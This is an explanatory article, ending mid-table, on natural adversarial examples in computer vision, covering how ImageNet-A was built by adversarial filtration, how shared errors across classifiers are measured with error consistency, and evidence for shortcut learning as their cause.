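# Natural images that fool many independently trained vision models

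## What natural adversarial examples are and how shared failure is measured

Natural adversarial examples are unedited photographs that computer vision models mislabel but people can usually identify correctly. The best-known collection is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). In one of its photographs, ResNet-50, a 2015 model design then in wide use, labelled a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The paper's 2021 version shows this photograph beside one of a dragonfly, which the same model labelled as a manhole cover, also with 99% confidence.

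Vision models of other designs, trained separately, also got most of these photographs wrong, even though nobody had used those models to choose the images. The errors may have a common cause, meaning a single factor that makes several models fail together. This possibility matters to anyone who runs several models side by side in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes.

### Classifiers, accuracy and training runs

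An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs, and the version most researchers use has 1,000 classes, such as Persian cat and garbage truck. The classifier computes a score from 0 to 100% for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score, and that score is its confidence. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct.

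If a classifier is well calibrated, answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, but the way confidence is calculated doesn't guarantee this. One wrong answer of "sea lion" at 99% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get one in a hundred answers wrong at that confidence, and this example came from a deliberate search for errors.

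A model's architecture is the number of layers of computation it has and how they connect. A training run adjusts millions of numbers in the model, which usually start at random values, until the model labels its training photographs well. Two runs on one architecture give two different models. Independently trained models come from separate runs, but they may still share training photographs, an architecture, a training method, or the preprocessing that crops and resizes each picture.

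### Photographs that nobody altered

A natural adversarial example is an unmodified real-world image that a model misclassifies although people can usually classify it. A smear that nobody could identify does not qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%, based on their own graduate students. The team had graduate students memorise the class list to build the test set, so people who have never seen the list might do somewhat worse. Whether an image qualifies also depends on the model. The squirrel is a natural adversarial example for ResNet-50, but not for a classifier that labels it a fox squirrel.

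The name comes from an older line of work on images that an attacker has altered. Researchers first reported such adversarial examples in deep neural networks in 2014. The attacker starts from a photograph *x* with correct label *y* and looks for an altered image *x′* that makes the model's loss as large as possible, the loss *L* being a number that grows as the model does worse:

maximise L(x′, y), with every pixel of x′ within ε of the same pixel in x

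In the usual method, the attacker computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, changes each pixel slightly in that direction, pulls back any that have moved further than ε, and repeats. Hendrycks and colleagues ran ten such rounds in their training experiments, with ε no larger than 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, which is small enough that the picture looks the same to a person.

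A natural adversarial example is an image that fools a model without anyone changing its pixels. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) attributes the error to something already present in the scene. A researcher may still act as a kind of adversary by searching for such images, as happened with ImageNet-A. Building a test set by keeping only the images that a chosen model gets wrong is called adversarial filtration, and the chosen model is called the filter model. ImageNet-A used a pair of ResNet-50s as its filter model.

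Pixel-altered images and natural adversarial examples also differ in how well they transfer, meaning how often images made or chosen to fool one model also fool models that weren't used to make or choose them. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing 2018 work by Su and colleagues, note that most pixel-altered images made against one model transfer only to models of the same family. The filtered photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected transferred to every family they tested. An attacker could therefore fool a model without computing anything, by copying the kind of picture that models are known to misclassify.

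The phrase has also had a narrower meaning. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) defined a natural adversarial image as one that a classifier gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change. Such an image must lie close to the border between two labels. The current sense doesn't require this, so the squirrel counts whether or not a tiny change would make the classifier label it correctly.

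### Three kinds of agreement

Two models with similar accuracy can fail on different images, and when they fail on the same image, they can give different wrong answers. Both happen more often than one might expect.

Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 images right could fail on the same 100 images or on two sets of 100 with no image in common, so equal accuracy doesn't show whether they share errors. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) encountered this limitation in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, which compared models with people on distorted pictures. Under mild distortion, vision transformers, which split the image into patches and relate them to one another, were often at least as accurate as older convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Yet the transformers' errors resembled people's errors less than the convolutional networks' errors did.

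Shared failure means an error that several models make on the same image, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Which wrong answer each model gives is also informative. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) imagine two equally accurate systems, one of which classifies bears as cats and the other bears as books. They also compare models to students taking a multiple-choice exam. If two students keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding of the course, or the question may be ambiguous.

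People can also agree on which images they get wrong to a different degree than they agree on the wrong label. In the 2026 experiments, people failed on the same images to a similar degree under uniform noise and blurring, but they agreed far more often on the wrong label under noise. Xu and colleagues describe an image that produces such agreement as containing a false lead, meaning that it hides the right class and suggests a particular wrong one.

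Sometimes models fail on the same inputs and also give the same wrong labels. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten architectures at classifying individual pixels in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. Of the resulting 17,790 wrong predictions, 83% labelled class 8 as class 15. The reverse error occurred only 424 times. Hyperspectral pixels are very different from ordinary photographs, but shared errors are counted the same way for both.

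### What independence would mean

The errors of two models are statistically independent if the chance that both are wrong equals the product of the chances that each is wrong:

P(A and B both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)

If two models each miss 10% of images and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same image 1% of the time. Model B's chance of missing an image would still be 10% even when model A has missed it.

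Models trained separately can still make correlated errors, because they are tested on the same images and some images may be harder than others. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, every model classifies 800 correctly and has an independent 50% chance of misclassifying each of the other 200. Each of two models then gets about 900 right. Both are wrong on about 50 images, a quarter of the 200, whereas if their errors were independent over the whole set, they would share about 10. The extra overlap comes entirely from differences in image difficulty. The difficulty of an image, written θ, is the probability that a model drawn at random from a given population misclassifies it. In this example, θ is 0 for the 800 easy images and 0.5 for the rest.

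Shared training photographs can also make the models' errors dependent. If wood appears behind most pictures of nails in the training set, two separate runs can both learn to associate wood with the label "nail", and different random starting values will not prevent this.

With more than two models, researchers can test whether errors are independent by shuffling them. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), a study of magnified photographs of skin, every model misclassified the same 823 images. To find out how many to expect by chance, the researchers redistributed the errors 100,000 times as though every image were equally likely to be missed. Nearly all of the shuffles produced between 0 and 3 images that every model got wrong, so the actual errors were far from independent. This test does not identify the cause, but the researchers list properties of the images, biases from training,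 and shared data and architectures as possible explanations.

### Error consistency

The standard measure for a pair of models is error consistency, written κ, which measures how consistently two classifiers get the same images right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted it in *Beyond accuracy* from a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree.

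The calculation needs two quantities. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images on which the models are both right or both wrong. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what independent models with the same accuracies p1 and p2 would reach:

c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. Then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

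The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and a κ of 1 means agreement is complete.

Now take two models, each 90% accurate, that are both wrong on 6% of images. Independence predicts 1%. Spread over 1,000 images the outcomes are these:

| Outcome | If errors were independent | In this example |
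|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only A wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only B wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |

The models agree on 860 + 60 images, so c_obs = 0.92. The expected agreement is c_exp = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. That gives κ = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ equals a copying rate for two models of equal accuracy. With κ = 0.56, the counts in the table are those we would get if model B copied A's result, right or wrong, on 56% of images and was right or wrong at random on the rest, with its usual 90% accuracy. The copying is hypothetical, but it makes κ more concrete. B is wrong on 60 of the 100 images that A misses, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

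A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, but the models' accuracies limit the values κ can take. Two models that are each 90% accurate and never miss the same image still agree on 80% of images, because both are right that often, so κ cannot fall below about −0.11. Unequal accuracies lower the maximum. If one model is 90% accurate and another is 70% accurate, their errors overlap most when the weaker model misses every image the stronger one misses. Expected agreement is then 0.66 and observed agreement is 0.80, so κ is only 0.41. A low κ between a strong model and a weak one is therefore poor evidence that they fail on different images.

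κ can't measure shared failure when either model is always right or always wrong. It is undefined if both models are perfect, because the formula then divides zero by zero. If only one model is always right or always wrong, κ is exactly 0, whatever the other does. ImageNet-A contains only images that the filter models got wrong, so κ between a filter model and any other model on that set is 0, even if the other model also misses nearly all of the images. For filtered test sets, the natural measure of shared failure is the plain accuracy of models that played no part in the filtering, with lower accuracy indicating more shared failure.

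κ is noisy too. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 images. They advise using at least 1,000, with both models at around 75% accuracy and not above 90%, which puts the worked example right at the edge of what they would recommend. When they put intervals around published comparisons of vision models with people, many of the reported differences between models disappeared into the noise.

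Xu and colleagues also measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. Their measure, misclassification agreement, applies the κ formula to the models' labels on only the images that both get wrong. Suppose the two models chose the same wrong label on 45 of the 60 shared errors in the table, and chance alone would produce a match 5% of the time. Misclassification agreement is then (0.75 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.74. On ImageNet-A, this measure distinguished an architecture called Inception from other convolutional networks, as did measures taken from the models' internal activity, but κ showed little of this difference.

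A high κ does not prove that two models work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort differently but always produce the same output. Similarly, the coin-toss models agree on 90% of images, which gives κ = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44, but this calculation uses no information about how either model works. Distinguishing the possible reasons for shared failure therefore requires more than κ. The literature offers four such reasons, and more than one can apply to the same photograph.

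One possible explanation for shared failure is that models trained on similar photographs learn the same shortcuts. These are cues, such as an object's usual background, that predict the label in the training data but do not define the object. The models then fail together when a distribution shift (a difference between the training and test images) makes the cue point to the wrong label. Another possible explanation is that some images are intrinsically difficult, with a high θ for almost any model, however it was trained. Image selection may also be responsible, since a test set made up only of one model's errors can make shared failure look more common than it is among photographs at large. Cropping and scale may also cause many of the failures, because standard preprocessing can leave the object tiny, off to one side or partly cut away before the model receives the image.

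## ImageNet-A: how the images were found and how other models did on them

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs of familiar things, discarding those that a ResNet-50 labeled correctly, and picking 7,500 of the rest by hand. They then tested models that they hadn't used to filter the photographs. Most of these models labeled fewer than 10% of the photographs correctly, while ordinary classifiers are about 90% accurate on ImageNet's own test photographs of the same classes.

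### Choosing 200 classes

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard to tell apart. A model that labels a Norwich terrier as a Norfolk terrier is wrong, but most people would make the same mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted errors that anyone would find egregious, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle, so they cut the list to 200 classes.

They left out rare classes such as snow leopard, and classes whose appearance had changed a lot since 2012, such as iPod. They dropped spiral because it covers too many kinds of object, and valley because it often appears in the background of photographs of other things. They kept only some of the classes that tended to overlap, so bee is on the final list but honeycomb and bee house are not. The remaining classes, which include stingray and cheeseburger, still cover most of ImageNet's broad categories.

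The pruning seems to have worked. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which sorted the mistakes of 962 models by type, put errors due to overlapping classes below 0.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with up to 8.5% on ImageNet. Class overlap therefore explains very little of the errors described below.

### Filtering the photographs

The team needed a huge pool of photographs because a good classifier gets most pictures right. They took animals mainly from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife, and objects from Flickr, where users tag their pictures. They also used the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was much too small, since some classes would have had no photographs left after the first round of filtering.

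The team filtered the images with two ResNet-50s, both trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained one further on the 200 chosen classes, and for the other they ignored the scores for the other 800 classes. The two models were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes.

Each model labelled ten crops of every photograph. By convention these are the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. A photograph *x* with correct label *y* stayed in the pool only if it met two conditions for both models:

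label(crop k of x) ≠ y for every k from 1 to 10

confidence in y ≤ 15%

The crop condition excludes any photograph that a model gets wrong in the centre crop but right in one corner, so every remaining photograph was mislabelled in all 20 attempts. These photographs are harder for ResNet-50 than a random sample of its errors would be.

The 15% condition removes near misses, such as a dragonfly photograph for which a model gives 35% to "bee" and 30% to "dragonfly". Hendrycks and colleagues wanted errors more like those an attacker causes by altering pixels, where the model has little confidence in the correct class. The condition doesn't require high confidence in any wrong class, because the other 85% or more can be spread over many of them. ResNet-50's 99% confidence that the squirrel was a sea lion was much higher than the condition required.

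Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others among the remaining images. To get a wide variety of errors, the team made a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times. As a result, the number of times a mistake appears in ImageNet-A is a poor guide to how often models make it on photographs in general.

Graduate students then spent several months choosing photographs from the shortlist. Basart (2021), one of the paper's co-authors, explains in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that the students looked for pictures with a single, recognisable object from the right class. Many pictures in ImageNet's own test set show objects from several classes, and the usual ways of labelling photographs don't reliably catch this.

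### What happened to 81,413 dragonflies

Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers at each stage for one class, the dragonfly:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| After the basic filter | 8,925 | 11% |
| On the shortlist | 1,452 | 16% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 6% |

About one photograph in a thousand made it into ImageNet-A. According to Basart, the basic filter, which used ResNet-50, removed 89% of the photographs. That suggests ResNet-50 classified ordinary dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist reasonably well, so the difficulty of the final 80 photographs can't come only from the change of website.

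The shortlist also gives an idea of how varied ResNet-50's mistakes were. If each confusion could appear at most 15 times, the 1,452 dragonfly photographs must have received at least 97 different wrong labels (1,452 / 15 = 96.8).

People used their own judgement to choose the final 80 images from the remaining 1,452. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have chosen hundreds more.

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, an outside team (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) had ten volunteers draw a box around the labelled object in every photograph. The team dropped 127 of the 7,500 photographs (1.7%), either because they showed objects from different classes or because the volunteers couldn't recognise the object even when they knew the label. One "ambulance" photograph had no ambulance in it. Such faults are much too rare to explain a model getting 98% of the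 collection wrong.

### How models outside the filter did

On ImageNet-A, a model's answer is the highest-scoring of the 200 classes, and any scores for the other 800 classes are ignored. Random guessing would get 0.5% right. The filter models should get nothing right, because the team removed every image those models could label correctly. When Li and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, it did score 0.00%.

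Basart also trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, using the same architecture and training photographs as the filter models. It classified about 163 of the 7,500 photographs correctly, or 2.17%. If the original errors had been accidents of one training run, the new model should have done about as well on these photographs as it does on ordinary pictures.

Models with other designs did little better, at least at first. These are some of the results that Hendrycks and colleagues report:

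| Model | Design | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network from 2012 | 1.77% |
| VGG-16 | Plain stack of small filters | 2.63% |
| DenseNet-121 | Layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, new run | Same design as the filter models | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | Same family, about three times as many layers | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | ResNet with its filters split into parallel groups | 10.2% |
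| Res2Net-50 | ResNet that combines several scales within each block | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | Deeper version of Res2Net-50 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | Vision transformer | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 scored almost exactly the same as the new ResNet-50, although it connects its layers quite differently and was not used to choose the photographs. Its accuracy was about 88 percentage points below the roughly 90% expected on photographs of ordinary difficulty. If its errors had been independent of the filter models' errors, the filtering would not have lowered its accuracy.

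Basart counts images as transferring to an unseen model only if it does about as badly on them as the filter model. VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 meet that standard. Res2Net-152 and DeiT-base don't, since each classified more than a fifth of the photographs correctly. Transfer to them was partial, although DeiT-base still got 72% of the collection wrong.

The pattern also holds for models outside the original paper. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, 801 of the 962 models scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet scored close to zero on ImageNet-A, but above 80%, scores rose quickly with ImageNet accuracy.

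These results show that the photographs that fooled ResNet-50 also fool models with other architectures, but they don't show why. The models in the table were all trained on ImageNet, so they might have learned the same misleading cues from it. But the results would be much the same if the photographs were hard for any model of that period, for example because the dragonfly is tiny or half hidden. Accuracy scores also don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers.

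### How well people do

The estimate of roughly 90% human accuracy comes from graduate students who had worked on the dataset, and the team had chosen photographs partly because the object was recognisable. The estimate is good evidence that most of the photographs are recognisable, but it is probably too high for people who didn't help choose them.

Li and colleagues recruited four adults who had never seen any of the photographs and trained them on 600 ordinary ImageNet pictures, three from each class. To continue, each person had to label at least 90% of another 200 ordinary pictures correctly. Two of the four failed, which shows how much the task depends on knowing the classes. The other two labelled 600 pictures from a modified version of ImageNet-A and got 79.5% and 76.7% right.

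Those scores can't be compared directly with the 90% estimate for people, because Li and colleagues changed the test. They cropped away some of the background, which should make the object easier to find, but they also removed every picture that a ResNet-50 could label after cropping, which should leave harder ones. The best model they tested on this version scored 49.57%, still well below the estimate for people.

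The two people also tended to fail on different pictures. Both were wrong on 47 of the 600, compared with about 29 expected if their errors were independent, and their error consistency was κ ≈ 0.18. At least one of them was right on 92% of the pictures. That figure is rough because it comes from only two people, but it suggests that relatively few of the photographs are unrecognizable.

### ImageNet-O, a companion set of unknown objects

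A standard ImageNet classifier has no label for "none of these", so it gives every picture one of its known labels. When a picture shows something outside its list, the best it can do is give that label with low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues made a second collection, ImageNet-O, from pictures of such things that a classifier labels with high confidence.

They started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of the database, and removed the pictures in the standard 1,000 classes. From the rest they kept pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, then selected 2,000 by hand. The subjects include verdigris, the green coating that forms on copper, and the photosphere, the visible surface of the sun.

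To test a model, they mixed these pictures with ordinary ones from 200 known classes and ranked them by the model's confidence, lowest first. A good model would put the unknown objects first. Pictures below a confidence cut-off are flagged as unknown. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged pictures that really are unknown as the cut-off rises from flagging none of the unknown objects to flagging all of them. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the mix has 10,000 known objects and 2,000 unknown ones. A random ranking scores 2,000 / 12,000, or 16.67%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

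The new ResNet-50 scored 16.20%, DenseNet-121 16.11% and VGG-16 16.58%, all slightly worse than random. ResNet-152 reached 18.0% and DeiT-base 24.8%, so misplaced confidence also transferred between models, and better models improved more slowly here than on ImageNet-A.

But some of that confidence was justified. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected 400 random pictures from ImageNet-O and found that 20.2% of those they could judge contained an object from the standard 1,000 classes. For instance, the larger database has a class called "analytical balance", which is a type of scale, and "scale" is one of the standard classes. Other pictures had an object from a standard class somewhere in the scene. Correctly recognising such an object lowers a model's score, and stronger models are more likely to recognise it.

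The underlying problem remains even without the faults in the test. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes, such as a picture of a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Human annotators checked each picture. The researchers then paired a range of models with methods for detecting unknown objects, and set each detector to accept 95% of the known objects. Every combination wrongly accepted at least 51% of the unknown ones. For ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2%.

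Adversarial filtration can't explain these results, because Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't select pictures by whether a model failed on them. The pictures are still unusually difficult. The people who originally checked ImageNet accepted all of them, and 55% show something closely related to the class on the original label, such as a different breed or a sister species.

### What the team tried

A better training method might fix the low scores on ImageNet-A if they came from a simple flaw in training. The team tried several methods, and the results give some indirect evidence about the cause.

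Hendrycks and colleagues first tried adversarial training, in which a model trains on pictures that an attacker has altered to fool it. They used a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, on the 200 classes. With standard training, it scored 1.31% on ImageNet-A and 89.22% on ordinary photographs. Training against a ten-step attacker raised the ImageNet-A score to 2.69%, or about 100 more photographs, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 81.88%. Training with random noise instead of an attacker gave over half of the ImageNet-A gain. Adversarial training protects a model against tiny changes to pixels, but these photographs seem to be hard for some other reason.

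Basart reports a longer series of experiments on ResNet-50. Most of them use data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures to make them more varied:

| Change to training | What it involves | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training on ImageNet | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | Practice on attacked pictures | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | Replacing textures with those of artworks | 2.30% |
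| AugMix | Blending several altered copies of a picture | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Hiding a random patch | 4.4% |
| Moment Exchange | Swapping feature statistics between pictures | 5.5% |
| Mixup | Blending two pictures and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pasting part of one picture into another and mixing the labels | 7.3% |
| Places365 pretraining | Learning to recognise scenes first | 1.56% |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | Learning from about 14 million pictures first | 11.41% |

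Style transfer is the most direct of these tests. It makes texture an unreliable guide to the label, so a model has to rely more on shape. If reliance on texture caused most of the failures, the score should have risen a lot, but it rose by only 0.13 percentage points. In the ResNeXt-50 experiments, training only on restyled pictures raised the score from 1.31% to 2.09% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 65.87%. Texture may still mislead models on particular photographs, but these results make it an unlikely explanation for the collection as a whole.

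CutMix did best among the augmentations, adding about 385 correct answers. If models fail because they depend on one part of the picture, CutMix may help by often covering that part up. It may also help by mixing the labels, since Mixup, which mixes labels but covers nothing, did almost as well. Basart didn't run the experiments that would separate the two effects.

The pretraining results bear on whether the models fail together because they learned from the same photographs. A ResNet-50 pretrained to recognise scenes from the Places365 collection scored 1.56%, slightly worse than one without this pretraining. This is only weak evidence against shared training data as the cause, because the model then trained on ImageNet like all the others and could have learned any misleading cues at that stage. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many pictures as the standard training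 set, raised the score to 11.41%. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, found a much larger gain from pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures, which raised one ResNeXt-101's score from 10.2% to 45.4%.

Basart took the ResNet-50 that had scored 2.17%, trained it further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy was still below 2%. When it was allowed five guesses per photograph, they included the correct class less than 5% of the time, while five random guesses would include it 2.5% of the time.

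If a few misleading cues recurred throughout ImageNet-A, training on 6,000 corrected examples should have taught the model to rely less on at least some of them. The result is only limited evidence against recurring cues, because the model had only about 30 photographs per class and the team had deliberately limited how often any one confusion could appear, so what the model learned from one photograph might not apply to many others. A photograph can also fool many models for the same reason, even if the reason differs between photographs.

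Changes to architecture generally helped more than augmentation. Res2Net-50 scored more than twice as high as ResNet-152 with about a third as many layers, so depth alone did not determine accuracy. Another change, Squeeze-and-Excitation, uses a summary of the whole picture to strengthen some of a network's internal features and weaken others. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding it to a ResNeXt-101 improved accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet-A, Li and colleagues measured 5.85% accuracy without it and 14.17% with it. Two models trained on the same data can therefore perform almost equally well on the standard test and still differ noticeably on these photographs.

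The transformer DeiT-base scored 28.2%, but it is unclear how much of its lead came from the transformer design. Its standard training recipe includes both Mixup and CutMix, each of which had already tripled ResNet-50's score when Basart applied them separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute many of the failures to models' reliance on misleading colours, textures and backgrounds. They reached this explanation by looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, and none of these training experiments directly tested the part about backgrounds.

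## The view that models learn the same misleading cues

Hendrycks and colleagues describe green pasture as one of several misleading backgrounds. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a model can get most cow pictures right by responding to the grass. The model scores well on ImageNet's test photographs because they resemble the training photographs, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

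*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) uses shortcuts like this one to explain why separately trained models make similar errors. A more flexible architecture wouldn't change much, because it could use the same shortcuts.

### How one cue can mislead many models

Training rewards a model for right answers, whatever the answers depend on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set has as many shovels as brooms, and that there is snow in 90% of the shovel pictures but only 5% of the broom pictures. Now take a photograph of a shovel in a garden shed. The object's shape favours "shovel" by 5 to 1. The lack of snow favours "broom", because 95% of broom pictures have no snow and only 10% of shovel pictures have none. If shape and snow are unrelated within each class, the odds multiply:

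shovel : broom = (5 / 1) × (0.10 / 0.95) ≈ 0.53

So "broom" wins by nearly 2 to 1. A model can also mistake a broom for a shovel. If a broom's shape favours "broom" by 5 to 1 but the broom is lying in snow, which favours "shovel" by 18 to 1 (0.90 / 0.05), "shovel" wins by 3.6 to 1.

Any model that had learned the training set's statistics perfectly would make both mistakes, whatever its architecture, so neither mistake is a failure of learning.

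If models fail on ImageNet-A because they learned the same misleading cues, they should often give the same wrong answers as well as miss the same photographs, because each cue is associated with a particular class. Models that learned from photographs with different cues should make different errors. Removing the cue from the photograph or the training set should correct the error.

### The cues that Hendrycks and colleagues noticed

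Hendrycks and colleagues list these associations, among others:

| What is in the photograph | Label the models associate with it |
|---|---|
| Hummingbird feeder | Hummingbird |
| Snow | Shovel |
| Wood | Nail |
| Branches covered in leaves | White-headed capuchin (a monkey) |
| Dumpster | Garbage truck |
| Metal | Sundial |
| Thin lines spreading from a point | Harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) |
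| Tricycle | Bicycle |
| Digital clock | Keyboard or calculator |

The first five are shortcuts in the strict sense. A feeder is not part of a hummingbird, but the two often appear in the same picture, and a classifier learns to attach one label to the whole picture. In the last four, the cue is part of what the object looks like, as thin radiating legs are for a harvestman, but the model wrongly treats it as enough on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues call this overgeneralising. Photographs with unusual backgrounds would help with the first kind of error but might do little for the second.

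In the paper's frames of an American alligator swimming, the predicted label jumped between unrelated classes, including cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. A single shortcut does not easily explain this. If the model were responding to the water, it should have given the same wrong answer in every frame. The jumps look more like what happens when a picture gives only weak evidence for any class, so a small change can alter the prediction. A shortcut could explain shared failure here only if other models made the same jumps on the same frames.

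Some of the examples come with heatmaps marking the parts of the picture that most affected the model's answer. The list is still a set of impressions, because someone who looks through thousands of errors will remember the ones with an obvious explanation, such as a feeder with no bird. It also doesn't show how many of the 7,500 photographs fool models because of these cues.

### Sixteen networks and ten people

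Experiments that compared networks image by image provide better evidence that they share errors. Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 and used it to compare 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with ten people. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog or chair. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 classes into the same categories.

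Most of the pictures were not ordinary photographs. One set had "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An answer counted as correct if it matched the shape. The other two sets were line drawings and black silhouettes, both made by computer from photographs.

On all three sets, networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. On the cue conflict images, the average κ between two people was 0.33, while ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, reached 0.71. The closest pair among the sixteen networks was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which reached 0.79 on the line drawings even though one has 121 layers and the other 18, connected differently. That figure is probably slightly too high, since it is the highest of 120 pairs and comes from only 160 drawings.

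The cue conflict result demonstrates the proposed mechanism. The researchers gave each picture a misleading texture, and networks with different designs made errors on the same pictures. The results on the other two sets are harder to explain if texture is the main problem, because line drawings and silhouettes have almost no texture, and the networks still failed on the same pictures.

Networks might also fail on the same pictures because those pictures are hard for any viewer. If so, people should have trouble with them too, which the comparison with people was meant to test. On the cue conflict images and line drawings, κ between networks and people was close to zero (0.068 for ResNet-50 on the cue conflict images), and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks and people very likely use different strategies.

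However, the networks were much less accurate than the people, which limits how high κ can go. The last column below gives the highest κ that a person and a network with average accuracy could have reached:

| Image set | Pictures | Average accuracy, people | Average accuracy, networks | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1,280 | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 160 | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
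| Silhouettes | 160 | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half of the maximum possible at these accuracies. A typical person missed about 25% of the pictures that ResNet-50 missed and about 10% of the pictures that it got right. So people tended to find the same pictures hard, and this experiment doesn't rule out intrinsic difficulty. The silhouette results fit this reading too. The accuracy gap was smaller there, and the agreement between people and networks was clearly above chance and rose with the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

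Geirhos and colleagues also tried ordinary ImageNet photographs, but with only two people. Accuracies were around 96%, too high for a reliable κ, so the result for unaltered photographs is weak evidence.

### Training without labels

All sixteen networks learned from the same photographs with the same labels. To see whether the labels mattered, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared 24 ordinary networks with eight self-supervised ones, which learn from photographs without labels. The versions tested were trained to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of one photograph, and different descriptions to different photographs.

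On the same three sets of altered images, κ was as high between a self-supervised network and an ordinary one as between two networks of the same kind. Most of the self-supervised networks also relied more on texture than on shape. Even for the least texture-dependent of them, three versions of SimCLR, about 60% of decisions matched the texture, a share similar to that of the ordinary network Inception-v3.

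This fits the idea that the shared errors come from the photographs, which the two groups have in common. But the groups also had other things in common. All eight self-supervised networks used the ResNet-50 architecture, and each needed a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels to assign class names. Training that layer could have brought back some of the similarity.

The networks did not always give the same wrong answer. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, each network began to put almost all of them in one category. For ResNet-50 the category was "knife", while for three of the self-supervised networks it was "clock". This is only weak evidence against shortcuts, because heavy noise is very different from a misleading background. But it shows that networks can fail on the same pictures even when no cue leads them to the same label.

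### Changing the training data or the architecture

If shared shortcuts in the data cause the agreement, then changing the data should reduce κ more than changing the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2021. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with four other models:

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Restyled photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
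| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, restyled training data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

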